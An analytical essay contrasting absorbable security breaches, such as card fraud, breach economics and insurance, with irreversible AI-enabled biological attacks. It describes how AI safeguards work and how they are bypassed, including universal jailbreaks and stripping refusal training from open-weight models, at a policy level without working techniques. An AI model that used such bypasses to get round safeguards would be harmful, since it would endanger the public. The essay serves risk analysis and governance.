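# Tolerable Security Failure and Irreversible AI Misuse

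## Breaches that can be absorbed and misuse that cannot be undone

Banks, shops and software companies accept that some attacks on their computer systems will succeed. They rely on noticing these attacks, repairing the damage and repaying the people who lost money. AI developers protect their models in a broadly similar way, but an approach that tolerates some failures may not make sense for models that might one day help a person kill a very large number of people.

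Suppose a thief copies a card number from a shop's database and buys a television with it. The cardholder spots the charge, and the bank refunds the money, cancels the number and posts a new card. The bank or the shop usually bears the cost, and the police may never find the thief. But a month later the cardholder is in roughly the same position as before the theft.

A pathogen that passes from person to person cannot be recalled once someone releases it. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, ranks biological weapons as its greatest concern among the weapons AI might help to create, because pathogens infect, replicate, kill and spread, often without anyone noticing. By the time doctors recognise the outbreak, it may have reached cities the attacker never visited. Isolation and vaccines can limit further harm, but they cannot reverse the deaths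 that have already occurred.

The theft of the card number is a breach, meaning that someone gets past a security measure and reaches the data or systems it was meant to protect. Banks could prevent far more breaches than they do, for instance by telephoning every customer before every purchase, but customers would leave. Instead, banks tolerate residual risk, the risk that remains after protective measures are in place and that someone has decided to accept. Companies have formulas for how much of it to accept.

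### Penetrate and patch

Some of the first people to study computer security for the US military thought that living with holes was a mistake. They criticized "penetrate and patch", the practice of attacking a system to find its holes and fixing them one at a time, without proving that none remain. James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) reported successful attacks on systems that were called secure because their known bugs had been fixed. Roger Schell, an Air Force officer who had broken into military computers with official permission, explained in *Computer Security* (1979) why this kept happening. The defender had to find every hole because an attacker needed only one, and new attackers found new holes even after earlier teams had found all they could. Repairs could also create holes. Honeywell corrected every implementation flaw that Schell's team had reported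 in Multics, the best-designed system the team had met, and the team got back in through a hole that the corrections had created.

Anderson and Schell wanted to route every access to data through one component small enough to be proved correct. Mainstream computing mostly took a different approach, and hardly anyone runs a mathematically verified operating system on a laptop. Phones and browsers download fixes automatically and confine each app or web page to a compartment that limits what a successful attacker can reach. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan credit the defeat of early internet worms to better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, better patching and "bug bounties", payments to outsiders who report holes. Verification also had a practical drawback. When Schell told a conference in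 2013 that the techniques of the 1980s had produced bug-free software, a fellow panellist replied, in Cryptosmith's *The "Bug-Free Software" fallacy* (2013), that such software was too hard to patch and that its owners kept it safe with physical security and procedures.

The critics were right that security holes would keep appearing, but the commercial world found that it could cope with them. Schell had already given a reason why it might. Civilians harmed by a wiretap can seek legal redress, he wrote, whereas the military has to prevent the loss in the first place, since "we cannot sue the KGB". He added that the damage from losing a gamble on security depends on what the computer protects, and could range from a loss of personal privacy to a surprise attack. An AI chatbot is a commercial product with commercial security, but some of the knowledge behind its safeguards may be capable of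 damage near the top of that range.

### How developers protect a hosted model

A hosted model runs on its developer's computers, and users reach it over the internet. The developer therefore sees their requests and the model's answers, and can check both. A safeguard is any measure that stops or detects harmful use of a model, and developers use several together.

According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), refusal training is the first line of defence, but it is not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. People or other AI systems give feedback on the model's replies, and the model learns to turn down harmful requests. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests for cyberattack requests, reported in *Path to Astra* (2026), its Astra model refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate still leaves about one request in twelve for the other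 layers to deal with.

The next layer is classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller AI systems that read requests and replies as they pass and block the ones that look dangerous. The developer has to choose how readily they block. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a weaker model, because harmful and beneficial work in biology can look alike. By August it had a more precise classifier, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

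Other checks work after the model has answered. Offline monitoring reviews past conversations with more computing power than a live classifier can use, and shows the developer which attacks are getting through. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that suspends a user who keeps sending suspicious requests, then bans the account, and in egregious cases reports the person to the authorities. The developer also pays for reports of new attacks and updates its models against them every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) sets a looser target of days to weeks for such repairs.

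This stacking is usually called defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says its purpose is to "limit the impact of individual safeguard failures". It is also a form of penetrate and patch, with more layers and faster repairs. Developers are open about this. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company uses this strategy because it suspects that no developer can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

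A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak gets past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests, and Anthropic is most concerned about those that extract detailed, accurate answers to most questions in a field. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they examined. These jailbreaks were becoming harder to find, though. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of a model released six months later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026.

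Almost none of this protection remains once a developer publishes the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can no longer monitor, patch or withdraw it. The UK AI Security Institute found that users can remove refusal training cheaply and switch off any classifiers that came with the model. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that such models are at most a few months behind the leading hosted ones.

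### A bypass, an answer and an attack

In arguments about safeguards, people tend to conflate a user bypassing a safeguard, the model giving a harmful answer, and an attack succeeding, but each of these can happen without the next.

A bypass may yield nothing useful. Some jailbreaks make the model markedly less capable, sometimes a second layer catches what the first one missed, and sometimes the user could easily have found the answer elsewhere. Anthropic made that last point about the bypass that led the US government to restrict Fable 5 in June 2026, saying that many less capable models could find the same software flaws. The important measure is uplift, which is how much having the AI model increases a person's chance of causing harm. Uplift can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks uses the example of Log4Shell, a software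 flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw at that time would have rated as serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

Someone who gets a harmful answer from a model still has much to do before they can carry out an attack. The UK AI Security Institute cautions that a model's compliance with a request may not indicate risk, since it does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. (The institute also saw models answer some malicious requests directly, without any bypass.) Biosecurity experts whom Anthropic consulted said that weapons work takes considerable knowledge and skill, is prone to failure, and often depends on one or more bottleneck steps. Most of the help a model could give would come through repeated exchanges over a long period, so the company's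 strictest safeguards do not aim to stop someone from extracting a single commonly available fact, such as the formula of a nerve agent.

Clymer and colleagues build these distinctions into their method. Hired attackers try to evade the safeguards, and the developer plots the number of harmful requests each attacker gets fulfilled against the hours spent. A separate curve relates the time a novice spends on an attempt, defined as more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm, to the chance that it succeeds. The developer also estimates how long novices would be willing to keep going. The developer uses these estimates to calculate the risk with the safeguarded model available, then subtracts the risk that existed without it. The inputs are uncertain, and some are expert guesses, but the method clearly distinguishes the number of jailbreaks from the number of expected deaths.

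The opposite mistake, trusting safeguards because no attacks have been recorded, is just as easy to make. A clean record may mean that the safeguards work, that nobody capable has tried yet, or that nobody has noticed an attack. Schell recalled that Germany trusted its Enigma cipher machines throughout the Second World War because it had no direct evidence that the British were reading the messages.

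### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Harm is irreversible when nobody can repair it, compensate for it or contain it once it has happened. The word "irreversible" covers at least three claims, which differ greatly in importance.

In the weakest sense, a harm is irreversible if nobody can restore what was there before. This is true of any death, and of a leaked medical record, which no one can make secret again. Such harms are common, and societies do not usually demand near-certainty that they will be prevented. Driving remains legal, for example, although people die in car crashes every day.

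A stronger claim is that nobody can compensate for the loss. Courts award money for wrongful deaths. No one thinks the money makes up for the death, but it supports the family and gives companies a reason to take care. This system would fail after an attack with millions of victims, because neither the attacker, the developer, nor any insurer could pay. Schell's remark about the KGB is also relevant, since compensation fails when there is nobody to sue.

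The strongest claim is that there is no second attempt. Penetrate and patch works only if defenders can still apply what they learn from a failure. A bank that loses money to a new fraud can close the hole before many more thieves use it. A developer might fix a jailbreak within a day of learning that someone had used it to make a pathogen. The fix would help against the next attacker, but it would not stop the outbreak already under way, and if that outbreak ended civilisation, no one would be left to benefit from the lesson.

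If an epidemic killed ten thousand people before health services contained it, the dead could not be brought back and the losses largely could not be compensated, but society would get a second attempt. Most cyberattacks do much less harm than that. 80,000 Hours, which takes AI catastrophe very seriously, concedes that the most damaging cyberattacks would not come close to causing extinction, though they might lead to weapons that could.

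### The two positions

One position holds that society can recover from most AI harms, and that the methods that made computing tolerably safe will work again. Kapoor and Narayanan argue for resilience, society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm, whatever its source. Worms once did billions of dollars of damage and 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline, but the solution was better software, not restricted access to computers. Automated tools have outperformed humans at finding software flaws for years, and they became a mainstay of defence even though anyone could download them. Society can also impede biological attacks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, because an attacker with perfect instructions still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Such barriers work equally well whether the attacker used a hosted model, an open-weight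 model or a textbook. Nonproliferation, which means preventing harm by restricting who can obtain a dangerous capability, depends on a single chokepoint. With open-weight models a few months behind, it delays access by a few months, and a longer delay would require ever tighter control over what people may build and publish. On this view, if one company's model had a flawless safeguard, attackers would mostly switch to a different model.

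The other position holds that extreme stakes require assurance, meaning evidence gathered before deployment that justifies confidence that failures will be rarer than a stated rate. Detection, repair and compensation come too late once a pathogen is spreading. A popular model has hundreds of millions of users, and its safeguards must stop every attempt by every user who means harm. The physical obstacles that stop amateurs today may not last, since 80,000 Hours expects automated laboratories to lower them. Anthropic already judges that Fable 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. A clean record gives little reassurance, because the first clear sign of failure could be the catastrophe itself. The developer should therefore have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated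 setting. A developer who cannot make that case should not release the dangerous capability. In the example from Clymer and colleagues, the developer must show that expected large-scale harm stays below a fixed threshold, and must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access before the estimate crosses it.

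## How companies budget for security breaches, and the losses they cannot absorb

A company that accepts some breaches still has to decide how much to spend on preventing others. Economists treat this as an ordinary investment problem. This approach works well for stolen card numbers, but the paper that introduced its best-known version explicitly excluded catastrophes.

### The Gordon-Loeb model

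Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, considered a company deciding how much extra to spend on protecting one set of information, such as a customer list. Without extra spending, an attack succeeds with probability v and the expected loss is vL, where L is the cost of a breach multiplied by the probability of an attack.

Spending an amount z lowers the chance of a successful attack from v to S(z,v). The company's expected gain is the fall in its expected loss, minus the bill:

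[v − S(z,v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar spent on security reduces the expected loss, but by less than the dollar before it. A company therefore gains the most by spending until one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. This happens when −S_z(z,v)L = 1, where S_z is the rate at which the breach probability changes as spending rises. Each dollar beyond that point prevents less than a dollar of expected loss.

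The best level of spending depends on the shape of S. Gordon and Loeb calculated it for two families of functions, v/(αz+1)^β and v^(αz+1), where α and β measure how effective the spending is. In both families, it is always below 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss.

Mathematicians later generalised the result, and the factor 1/e can be derived in a few steps. In both families, each dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining breach probability than the dollar before it. Suppose the best level of spending cuts the probability from v to uv. The remaining expected loss is then uvL. The last dollar reduced the expected loss by one dollar, so it removed a share 1/(uvL) of the remaining probability. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share, so cutting the probability to uv took at most uvL × ln(1/u) dollars. The maximum value of u × ln(1/u) is 1/e, reached when u is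 1/e, so the best level of spending cannot exceed vL/e.

Suppose a company is certain to face an attack, has a v of 0.2, and would lose $10 million from a breach. Its expected loss is $2 million, and the ceiling on its security spending is about $736,000. In the second family, the company spends up to this ceiling when its first dollar of security prevents $2.72 of expected loss. That spending lowers the chance of a breach from 20% to 7.4%. The company stops there because the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss, and it knowingly accepts a 7.4% chance of losing $10 million. If security were more effective, the company would spend less, since it could get most of the benefit for less money. If even the first dollar prevented less than a dollar of expected loss, it would spend nothing.

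By this reasoning, some information is not worth defending at all. In Gordon and Loeb's example from the second family, with a potential loss of $400,000, extra spending is worthwhile only if v is between roughly 0.1 and 0.7. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it protection costs too much for what it achieves.

The 37% figure depends on the shape of S and requires smooth spending with no fixed costs. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Jan Willemson (2006) built functions that satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's stated conditions but justify spending up to 50% of the expected loss. When he relaxed one technical condition, the figure could come arbitrarily close to 100%. His examples start from a threat that a company can eliminate completely for a finite price. A nearly complete fix can be worth almost the whole expected loss, though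 never more than that to a company that cares only about averages.

Gordon and Loeb also assume that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average losses and is indifferent between a certain loss of $2 million and a 20% chance of losing $10 million. The company faces a single threat in a single period, and attackers do not change their behaviour when it improves its defences. L covers only the company's own losses, so harm to customers counts only if it leads to lawsuits against the company or lost sales. Gordon and Loeb also assume that the loss stays below some very large amount. They say the model does not cover national or public assets, or other cases where a loss could be catastrophic, because decision makers facing a loss that large would pay to avoid the gamble.

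### Who pays for a stolen card

Card payments fit the model much better. Fraud cost the card industry and its customers $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026). That was 6.43 cents per $100 of card volume, down from 6.58 cents the year before. The trade publication expects annual losses to reach $48.5 billion by 2034, but it expects the rate to keep falling because card use will grow faster than fraud.

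The losses are also steady from year to year. Business Quarter's *UK card fraud losses rise to £594.9m* (2026) gives the British total for 2025 as £594.9 million, compared with £592.5 million in 2024 and £620.6 million in 2019. A bank that can predict next year's fraud losses to within a few percent can budget for them as a regular expense.

The process starts with software that scores transactions as they happen and cardholders who check their statements for anything the software missed. In the US, a customer who reports an unauthorised debit payment starts a legal timetable, which the Federal Reserve examiner Scott Sonbuchner (2021) describes in *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*. The bank generally has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days (90 in some cases) if it lends the customer the disputed money in the meantime. It cannot require a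 police report before it starts investigating, and it must refund the payment unless it can show the customer authorised it. Credit card customers are liable for at most $50.

Banks routinely replace single stolen cards, but when thieves steal millions of card numbers at once, a bank has to choose between replacing every card immediately and waiting to see which numbers the thieves use. Graves, Acquisti and Christin (2014) estimated in *Should Payment Card Issuers Reissue Cards in Response to a Data Breach?* that waiting was cheaper. A later version of their analysis suggested that immediate replacement was cheaper, with a wide range of uncertainty. Banks can tolerate either policy because issuing a new number makes the stolen one worthless.

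Debit card fraud is the standard example of a well-compensated loss, but cardholders now bear a larger share of it. The Federal Reserve Board's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)* covers debit cards from larger US banks, where fraud losses rose from 7.8 cents per $100 in 2011 to 17.6 cents in 2023. Merchants absorbed 49.9% of the 2023 losses, the banks 28.3%, and cardholders 21.8%. In 2011, cardholders absorbed less than 2%.

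The US could probably have less fraud if it wanted to. In *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (2026), Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed calculated that in-person fraud on debit networks such as Visa and Mastercard took 14.2 cents of every $100 spent in 2023. The figure for all cards was 1.0 cent in Australia and 0.7 cents in the European Economic Area.

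### The case for modest security

Butler Lampson, a computer scientist then at Microsoft, thought that most people were right to buy little security. In *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004), he observed that a competent attacker could destroy or steal the information on almost any computer connected to the internet, or on millions of them at once. Yet customers who complained about security would not pay much for it or give up features to get it. Lampson took this as strong evidence that bad security was not costing them much.

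Lampson compared computers with houses and shops, where locks deter only casual intruders. Most of the protection comes from the police, who catch and punish enough burglars to make burglary a poor way to earn a living. Stronger protection is inconvenient, so people use bank safe deposit boxes only for valuables they seldom need. Practical security weighs the cost of protection against the cost of recovering from a loss multiplied by the probability of that loss. When protection costs more, Lampson wrote, it is better to accept the risk as a cost of doing business.

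Like Schell, Lampson made an exception for national security, where no court can punish the attackers. His argument also has a weakness in ordinary computing because, as he acknowledged in the published abstract, "it's hard to even find network attackers, much less punish them."

Fifteen years later the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko went further in *Cybersecurity Is Not Very Important*, which Fabius Maximus' *Why hackers haven't destroyed America* (2019) reprints in long excerpts. For decades, experts had demanded that companies rebuild their systems from the ground up, and had predicted a "digital Pearl Harbor" if they did not. The companies' accountants mostly refused, and Odlyzko thinks they were right. No cyberattack had done as much damage to a large population as Hurricane Maria did to Puerto Rico in 2017. The absence of disaster is more striking because many companies had not bothered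 to install simple protective tools that had existed for decades. Investors seemed to agree with the accountants. Home Depot's share price reached a high in the same year as its security breach, which *The New York Times*'s *Hacked vs Hackers Game On* (2014) called the worst of any retailer in history.

Odlyzko expects at least one digital Pearl Harbor and wants governments to prepare to recover from it as they prepare for earthquakes and storms. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he applied the same reasoning to biology, saying that protection against bioterrorism is not very different from protection against natural pandemics. This is a good argument for vaccines and hospital capacity, but neither it nor the example of card fraud helps a society decide how many attempted biological attacks it should be willing to let through.

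In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay* (2019), the security technologist Bruce Schneier accepted that Odlyzko's description was true so far. He worried that it would stop being true as computers gained control of physical objects, because security failures would then cause deaths as well as data loss.

### When it makes sense to tolerate losses

*You Can't Export-Control the Future* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2026) argues that AI policy is coming to look more like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than arms control. This seems right for a model that helps criminals write scam emails, because the scams add to losses that banks already detect and refund. For other kinds of misuse, it depends on whether they share the features that make fraud tolerable.

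Banks can predict card fraud losses because they are numerous and largely independent of each other. If a million cards each have a 1% chance of a $100 fraud in a given year, and the frauds are independent, the bank loses about $1 million a year, and the total rarely differs from that by more than 2%. If instead there is a 1% chance each year that a single flaw leads to a $100 fraud on every card, the average annual loss is still $1 million, but the bank typically loses nothing for decades and then loses $100 million at once. By then, it may have concluded from the years without losses that it was overspending on security.

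Card losses are also bounded, since a thief can usually take no more than the credit limit. They are visible because fraudulent charges appear on a statement, which lets a bank tell whether it is tolerating too many. Victims lose money, so repaying them compensates them nearly perfectly. Most card thieves want to get rich and stay out of prison, so lower profits and a higher risk of arrest can deter them.

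A biological attack that killed millions of people would have almost none of the features that let companies budget for security breaches. Attempts would be rare, so nobody could learn the loss rate from experience. The harm might have no useful upper limit, and the dead could not be compensated. The threat of arrest would do little to deter an attacker who wanted mass death or expected to die too.

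### NotPetya, the personnel files and the hospitals

Some ordinary cyberattacks have already broken several of these conditions, without coming anywhere near a pandemic.

On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers used the update system of a Ukrainian accounting program to spread NotPetya, malware that scrambled the contents of computers beyond recovery. It moved between machines through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, and it entered patched computers using passwords collected from the memory of infected ones. Companies far from Ukraine lost their networks within hours. Andy Greenberg, in *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), reported a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs.

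The losses from NotPetya were not independent. The victims ran the same operating system and many used the same accounting program, so one attacker could harm all of them with a single decision. The attacker got in through automatic updates, the same mechanism that makes penetrate and patch workable. Deterrence also failed. The US charged six Russian officers in 2020 but had no way to arrest them in Russia. Still, the damage was less than a third of what card fraud costs in a year, and Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days. Odlyzko could fairly count NotPetya among the disasters that society recovers from.

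Hackers whom US officials linked to China broke into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, and took background-check files on 21.5 million people. The files included forms on which applicants for security clearances had listed their debts, drug use, psychological treatment and foreign contacts. The hackers copied most of the files in 2014, and the agency noticed the intrusion in April 2015. It offered the victims credit monitoring, which is designed for identity theft and does not stop a foreign intelligence service from using the files to recruit or expose American officials. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints, which cannot be replaced.

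Fabius Maximus lists the theft as an example of hysteria, on the grounds that everyone had forgotten about it five years later. That may be correct, but we would expect people to forget the theft even if the files had been very useful, since spies don't tell their victims how they used what they stole.

Ransomware attacks on hospitals are highly visible, but money cannot undo the harm. Criminals encrypt a hospital's records and demand payment to unlock them, while staff divert ambulances and work on paper. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, in *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), compared Medicare patients at US hospitals during attacks with similar patients at other times and places. About 3 in 100 of these patients died in hospital in normal times, and about 4 in 100 died during an attack. They estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.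 The estimate does not identify which patients would have lived. In London, however, an NHS trust confirmed in 2025 that an attack on a pathology company had delayed one patient's blood test result, and that the delay had contributed to the patient's death.

A hospital that followed Gordon and Loeb's formula would count such a death only as a possible lawsuit. It could therefore correctly calculate the best security budget for its finances and still spend much less than would be best for its patients.

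### Heavy tails and insurance

Averages are also a poor guide when a few events cause most of the damage. Sasha Romanosky, in *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), found that the median data breach cost a company about $170,000, while the mean was nearly $6 million. Most companies could pay for a typical breach without much trouble. Loeb similarly notes in his lecture slides that many breaches don't significantly affect a company, but some can threaten its survival.

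A breach budget depends heavily on how quickly breaches become rarer as they get larger. In *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2010), Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette found that the chance of a breach exposing more than x people's records falls roughly as x to the power −0.7. A breach ten times as large is therefore about one-fifth as common, so each tenfold step up in size adds about twice as many stolen records in total as the step below it. If this pattern held at every size, the distribution would have no finite average, and an "expected loss" calculated from past breaches would keep growing as larger ones arrived. The pattern must end somewhere, because there are only so many people whose records can be stolen.

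*Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), by Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, reached a less alarming conclusion. It found no increase in the size or frequency of US breaches over a decade, and a log-normal distribution fitted their sizes well. This distribution also produces occasional giant breaches, but it has a finite average. Both studies counted records, which are an imperfect measure of financial losses and don't measure deaths. They also show that two reasonable curves can fit the same kind of data but give very different estimates for events larger than any in the sample.

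Insurers deal with this uncertainty by refusing to cover some of the most extreme losses. They can pool the risk of burglary across a thousand customers, but pooling doesn't help if all thousand claim on the same day. After the NotPetya cyberattack, the drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Its insurers disputed the claim, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts. New Jersey courts ruled for Merck because the exclusion's wording did not cover a cyberattack on a civilian company that provided accounting software to civilian customers. The remaining insurers settled in 2024.

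Insurers have since changed the wording. In August 2022, Lloyd's of London told its underwriters that standalone cyber policies starting from the end of March 2023 must exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. Many policies also exclude failures of shared infrastructure such as the power grid or the internet. A company can still insure against an ordinary ransomware attack, but it may have to rely on the government or its own savings if an attack hits everyone at once.

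### Liability for damage no developer could pay for

The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the US about $16 trillion, including the value of lives lost. An AI developer whose model contributed to a catastrophe on that scale could pay only a small part of the damages.

This weakens the developer's incentive to prevent the catastrophe. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion, and its AI model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $16 trillion of harm. The expected harm to society is $16 billion, but the developer can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million. Applied to these figures, the 37% ceiling would justify spending up to $5.9 billion on prevention based on society's expected loss, but at most $37 million based on the developer's. This use of the ceiling stretches the economic model behind it beyond its intended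 purpose. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof" because it cannot pay a court judgment larger than its worth.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to make AI developers pay for the risk of losses they could not absorb. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues for strict liability, under which a developer pays for certain harms even if it took reasonable care. He also argues that when an AI system causes a harm the developer can afford, and the accident reveals that the system might have caused something far worse, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk. The developer would then pay for that risk before a catastrophe happened. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance.

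Suppose releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a $50 million accident and a one in a million chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe. The catastrophe adds $16 million to the expected harm of the release. No court would ever hear a case about the catastrophe, so the developer would never pay for it, and the court has to recover this $16 million from the 1% of cases in which the smaller accident happens. That requires $1.6 billion in punitive damages on top of the $50 million. A developer that expected such an award would have a reason to spend money on preventing the catastrophe.

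US courts would struggle to make that award today. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and Weil accepts that his proposal would change this. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, but the award in this example is 32 times the compensation. A court would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened. Expert witnesses could easily disagree about that probability by a factor of a thousand, and the damages would vary by the same factor.

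Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), think lawsuits are useful but want regulation alongside them. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, is more opposed to relying on the courts. His *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that private bodies certify developers' safety practices, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over other people's misuse of their models. This would give developers clearer rules, but it would remove much of the financial pressure that Weil wants to create.

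Weil's scheme fits misuse poorly anyway. It depends on smaller accidents that come before the catastrophe and resemble it, and these are easier to imagine with a malfunctioning system than with a terrorist who succeeds on the first serious attempt. The developer would also argue that the terrorist's crime, not its model, legally caused the harm. If the terrorist had used an open-weight model from a foreign company, there might be nobody that plaintiffs could realistically sue.

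Compulsory insurance avoids some of these problems because the insurer has to price the risk before the release, but it pays only up to the policy limit. Cristian Trout, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), uses nuclear power as a precedent. US law requires each reactor operator to buy private insurance, and to contribute to a shared pool if an accident at any reactor costs more than that insurance covers. Together these layers provide about $16 billion, which is one-thousandth of Cutler and Summers's estimate of the losses from COVID-19. Operators owe nothing beyond that amount, and Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims.

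## Why a single irreversible success changes the calculation

A bank that stops 9,999 of every 10,000 attempted frauds can write off the one that succeeds. The same record against attempted mass murder would be much less reassuring, especially if many people tried.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt to carry out a mass-casualty attack with a model's help succeeds with probability p. Here p covers the whole chain, from getting past the safeguards to releasing the weapon. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If there are n attempts and none of them affects the others, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

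1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 9.5% over 1,000 attempts and about 63% over 10,000. Keeping it below 1% over 1,000 attempts requires a per-attempt chance near 1 in 100,000. These numbers are illustrative, and real attack probabilities are much harder to estimate. But when the overall risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so a developer whose model attracts ten times as many attempts must cut the per-attempt chance to about a tenth to keep the overall risk the same.

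Attackers also differ in skill. A group with a 1 in 20 chance of success adds about as much risk as 500 amateurs with a 1 in 10,000 chance each. A safeguard that stops only the amateurs could block nearly all harmful requests and still leave much of the risk.

Some attackers might have succeeded without AI. If each of the same 1,000 people would have had a 1 in 20,000 chance without it, the chance of at least one successful attack was already 4.9%. The model's uplift then accounts for 4.6 percentage points of the 9.5%.

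If a bank faces 1,000 independent attempts at ordinary fraud, each with a 10% chance of success, at least one is practically certain to succeed. That doesn't matter to the bank, because it cares only about the average success rate, and it can check within a year whether a new measure has lowered that rate.

The first example averages 0.1 attacks. About nine times in ten there is no attack, and otherwise there is usually one. A risk-neutral decision maker would multiply the probability by the loss, and so would have no reason to treat catastrophes differently on that basis alone. Catastrophes differ because the loss may be too large to absorb, and because defenders may not learn that their security is too weak until the loss has happened. At 1,000 attempts a year and a p of 1 in 10,000, five years would pass without an attack about 61% of the time.

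### Attempts that share a cause

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If someone posts a universal jailbreak online, everyone who copies it gets past the same safeguards, so their attempts are no longer independent.

The chance of at least one successful attack can be lower when every attempt depends on the same jailbreak. If 1,000 independent attempts each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. Suppose instead that no attempt can succeed unless a jailbreak circulates, which has a 1 in 100 chance of happening, and that each attempt then has a 1 in 100 chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 in both cases, but the chance of at least one falls to about 1%, because about ten would be expected to succeed if the jailbreak circulated. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether ten attacks at once would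 be more than ten times as bad as one, which seems possible if the victims all need the same hospitals and vaccines.

In practice, a published jailbreak is likely to raise the average too. Suppose a developer has two layers of safeguards, and each lets through one harmful request in ten. If the layers fail independently, one request in 100 gets past both. If someone who gets past both then has a 1 in 100 chance of completing an attack, p is again 1 in 10,000. Without independence, the developer can't multiply the rates this way.

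A 10% chance that someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats both layers for all 1,000 attempts would raise the overall chance of an attack from 9.5% to about 18.6%, because an attack would be almost certain once the jailbreak was published. Even if both layers were perfect against every other method, the overall chance would still be about 10%. Fixing the jailbreak quickly would help much more. If only 20 people could use it before the developer closed it, the chance that one of them completed an attack would fall from near certainty to about 18%. Publication may also increase n, because people who could never have found a jailbreak can copy one.

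### The value of waiting

A developer that doesn't know how dangerous its model is may be able to find out before releasing it. Economists worked out the value of such a delay in the 1970s, using decisions about whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the chance to learn more strengthens the case for postponing irreversible development. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. The OECD defines "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

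Suppose a model would earn 10 units in each of two periods, but there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous and releasing it will cause a loss of C. Releasing it now is worth 20 − 0.05C on average. If the developer waits one period, it forgoes 10 units but learns whether the model is dangerous. It then releases the model only if it is safe, which happens 95% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 10, or 9.5. Waiting is worth more than releasing now when C exceeds 210.

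When C is between 210 and 400, waiting is better than releasing the model now. A simple cost-benefit analysis that only compares releasing now with never releasing would miss this, because it favours release until C reaches 400. If C is 300, for example, immediate release is worth 5, never releasing is worth nothing, and waiting is worth 9.5.

This argument counts only average gains and losses, so it doesn't require any special fear of risk. It also doesn't require an enormous catastrophe, since a loss of 210 is only 21 times the model's gain in one period.

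### When only release teaches

The argument holds only if people can learn something by waiting, as biologists can by studying a forest while it is still standing. Hanemann (1985) explained in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land.

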